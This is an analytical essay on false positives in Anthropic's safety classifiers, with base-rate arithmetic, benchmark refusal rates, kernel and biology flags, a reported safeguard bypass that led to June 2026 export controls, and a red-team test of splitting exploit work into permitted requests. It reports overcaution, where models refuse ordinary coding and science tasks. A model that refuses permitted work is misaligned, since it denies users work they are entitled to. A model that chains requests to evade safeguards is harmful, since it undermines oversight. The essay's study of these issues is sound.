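Two stages help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and the second model wrongly flags 5%. If the mistakes are independent and the provider blocks only when both agree, it blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. If the second model repeats all of the probe's mistakes, the figure stays at 2%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

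The checks cover the files, search results and connected services that Claude reads and, according to Anthropic, Claude's memory. A user who switches back to the stronger model after a fallback may set off the same classifier again, because the original text is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message, but that may not help if a file triggered the classifier.

Long sessions give a classifier many chances to wrongly flag ordinary work. If each turn had a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, an agent that used all 350 turns of a D2K-Bench task would have about a 30% chance of at least one. The real chance would be lower because turns in a session resemble each other, so the mistakes would cluster. Even so, a very low error rate per request can interrupt a substantial share of kernel-tuning sessions.

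Some of the wrong flags are deliberate. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so a slightly disguised harmful request is still likely to be blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says in the Fable 5 system card that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and left precision for later. The wrong flags are more tolerable because a flagged request usually falls back to a weaker model instead of going unanswered.

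### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would find about one harmful request in every 106 flagged.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the share of requests that are harmful (p), the share of those that the classifier catches (c), and the false-positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless requests that it flags:

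```
share of flags that are correct = p*c / (p*c + (1 - p)*f)
```

| Harmful requests per million | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct flags in the first row only from 0.9% to 1.0%. A flag is good evidence against the user who triggered it only if the false-positive rate is much lower or harm is more common in the group of users being checked.

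The invented rates are close to those Anthropic has published for a different tool. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes self-assessment, in which Claude writes a short safety note about a conversation just after answering. On Fable 5, the notes flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is tolerable because self-assessment doesn't block anything, although Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for investigation. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

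For frontier LLM development, Anthropic's launch estimate that its limits would affect 0.03% of traffic puts a ceiling on false positives, at least for the original hidden safeguard. If the limits affect 300 requests in a million, the classifier can wrongly flag at most 300, which is far below 1%. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 300 were intended targets. If only 100 requests in the million were intended targets and the classifier caught 95 of them, about two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong.

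### What outside testers and Anthropic have measured

An average over all traffic can hide a high error rate in a small specialty. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. The classifiers in an earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers attributed the mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry rather than to the method.

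Kernel engineering is also a small and difficult speciality, full of pointers, memory errors and assembly-like code. Suppose that 100 requests in a million concern PTX and that a classifier wrongly flags 26 of them. The overall false-positive rate would rise by only 0.0026 percentage points, too little to notice in the average, but PTX programmers would lose about a quarter of their requests. Nobody appears to have published a false-positive rate for low-level code, so the chemistry result is only a reason to suspect a problem there.

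Anthropic's benchmark results show some effects of its classifiers on general programming. In the Opus 5 announcement, Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 took over during Frontier-Bench, a coding test, whenever the classifiers refused a call from Opus 5 or Fable 5. The published scores for those two models therefore include work by Opus 4.8, but the note doesn't give the share of refused calls. For Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, Digital Applied (2026) reports from the Fable 5 system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through.

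That is a high rate for a test of ordinary skills, though some of the tasks may have been close enough to security work that Anthropic meant to block them. Despite the blocks, Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 trailed the unrestricted Mythos 5 only slightly on nearly all the coding tests, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to fallback.

Outside testers ran into more interruptions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic work. The classifiers flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and the notice of the switch went into a separate log entry, where testers could easily miss it. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

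The website seconds0 found a different result for security in a smaller test. It put 120 harmless MMLU questions to Fable 5, which blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen security questions are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly one in five. The contrast with Vals AI could mean that the cybersecurity classifier mostly ignores textbook questions and reacts to practical tasks, which would hinder working engineers more than students.

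Users should still expect the most trouble with security work. Anthropic's help page warns of high fallback rates for people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine cybersecurity tasks. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's system card shows that it blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. For that comparison, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. The category includes secure coding, patching and incident response, but Anthropic doesn't report operating-system kernel or driver work separately.

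There is even less evidence about GPU kernels. The June complaints about PTX and GPU inference did not include the requests, so nobody else can check the complaints.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier LLM development. This is reassuring for kernel engineers, but the statement includes no figures, and it is unclear which mistakes Anthropic counts. The Fable 5.1 system card describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which might exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. However, in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, Anthropic uses the term for exactly those very low-risk requests that it blocks on purpose.

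Biology shows how quickly a bad classifier can improve. In June, Understanding AI was downgraded from Fable 5 for asking "What is protein?". Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Some of those fallbacks may have been correct, so mistakes did not necessarily fall by the same amount. But by September biology was among the three subjects with the lowest rates, and rewriting the rules with kernel engineers could presumably help with accelerator code.

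### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, one reported bypass led to its withdrawal everywhere. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

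Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If these findings are correct, the bypass gave no more help than models that anyone could already use. Anthropic described the result as routine defensive work that had fallen inside its safety margin. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

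Anthropic tightened the safeguards anyway. A new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't say how much more often. People who work on GPU kernels, drivers or operating-system kernels spend much of their time debugging memory faults, so they were probably among those affected.

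The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

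The episode gives providers a strong reason to tolerate false alarms. Anthropic went 18 days without its best public model because of one missed request, for something that much weaker models would have supplied, whereas a customer whose debugging request is wrongly flagged gets a somewhat worse answer. As long as the penalties are that uneven, providers will tend to set low thresholds for flagging requests, regardless of uplift. The severity scale that Anthropic has since proposed takes uplift into account, so it would help if governments adopted it.

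### What kernel code reveals about intent

A hospital that processes scans and a careless AI developer might need identical matrix kernels for an uncommon accelerator, so no classifier could tell the two users apart by reading the code.

A classifier can still recognise the subject of the code. The programming language and compiler settings often identify the chip, and the surrounding files may show what the kernel is for. An optimiser such as Muon, matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers and code that spreads work across thousands of chips would all suggest that somebody is training a large language model. But this evidence doesn't show what precautions the developer takes, which is what Anthropic says it worries about.

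Anthropic's limits on accelerator code are based on subject matter, so a classifier can enforce them accurately even if most of the people it stops are harmless. If the rule covers a university group that writes kernels for an experimental chip, flagging that group is correct and doesn't count as a false positive. A published false-positive rate, if there were one, would measure how well the classifier follows the rule. Neither that rate nor a better classifier would show whether the rule identifies dangerous developers.

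Exploit code contains much more evidence of its purpose than a GPU kernel does. It usually has a particular target and includes steps for defeating that target's protections, which few people need for anything but an attack. But the code doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack the target, since a penetration tester's exploit and a thief's may be identical.

Debugging an operating-system kernel falls in between. A driver developer and an attacker may both begin by asking why a certain input makes Linux write past the end of a buffer. Their requests differ later, when the developer asks how to fix the bug and the attacker asks how to control what gets written. A classifier that evaluates the whole conversation can allow the opening question and block the later request for control, but the earlier answers may already have helped the attacker. Blocking the opening question would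 stop the attacker sooner, but it would also stop the developer.

Even an attack on software can consist largely of ordinary requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for published vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from that model alone, but it reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic concluded that in 10 of them the testers had made a series of separate, permitted requests, each defensive or educational. Blocking such requests would also block a lot of normal programming.

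### Judging the user

A provider can also reduce wrong flags by looking at who is asking, because harmful requests are not spread evenly over customers. In the invented example, suppose 900,000 of the million requests come from accounts with long, clean records, and these include only 10 of the 100 harmful ones. If the provider applies the same classifier only to the remaining 100,000 requests, it catches about 86 harmful requests instead of 95, and its wrong flags fall from 10,000 to 1,000.

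Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards partly by considering "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list them. Such signals favour established customers, so a student with a new account would face a stricter check than a company that has paid for years. An attacker could also steal or buy an account with a good record, and when access is resold, an account's history is a poor guide to who is asking.

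Users' claims about themselves are also weak evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Verified access programmes require documents instead of such claims, but none covers accelerator code.

The June controls were an extreme case of judging the user. The government's rule depended on who the user was, but Anthropic could not apply it to individuals, so Americans lost access too. The settlement relied partly on a stricter check of content, which Anthropic could apply to everyone. Checks on users work badly on an anonymous public and best when people volunteer for them to get looser content rules, as in the verification programmes.

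### Error rates that would settle the matter

Anthropic could settle much of this dispute by publishing, for each classifier:

- the share of ordinary requests that it flags, separately for CUDA and PTX code, kernels for other chips, driver debugging and operating-system kernel development;
- the same share per session;
- the share of flagged requests that specialists judge harmless on review, with those inside the safety margin counted separately;
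- the share of harmful requests that it catches on examples written by outsiders.

Reviewers of accelerator flags would need a further question, which is how many of the flagged users were training large models at all.

Outsiders could measure the first item without Anthropic's help. According to its developer guide, Anthropic reports a blocked API request as a refusal and names the classifier responsible. A research group could send 10,000 ordinary kernel tasks to Opus 5.5 and count the refusals in each category. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that the true rate for such tasks was below about 0.03%. The group should also run each task on Opus 5 to measure how much users lose when a request is wrongly flagged.

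If the tests showed that ordinary kernel work almost never triggered a classifier, and that most accelerator flags involved developers of large models, the complaint about false alarms would be much weaker. If the flags mainly involved inference engineers, chip start-ups and university groups, Anthropic would have good reason to narrow the rule or offer those users a way to prove who they are.
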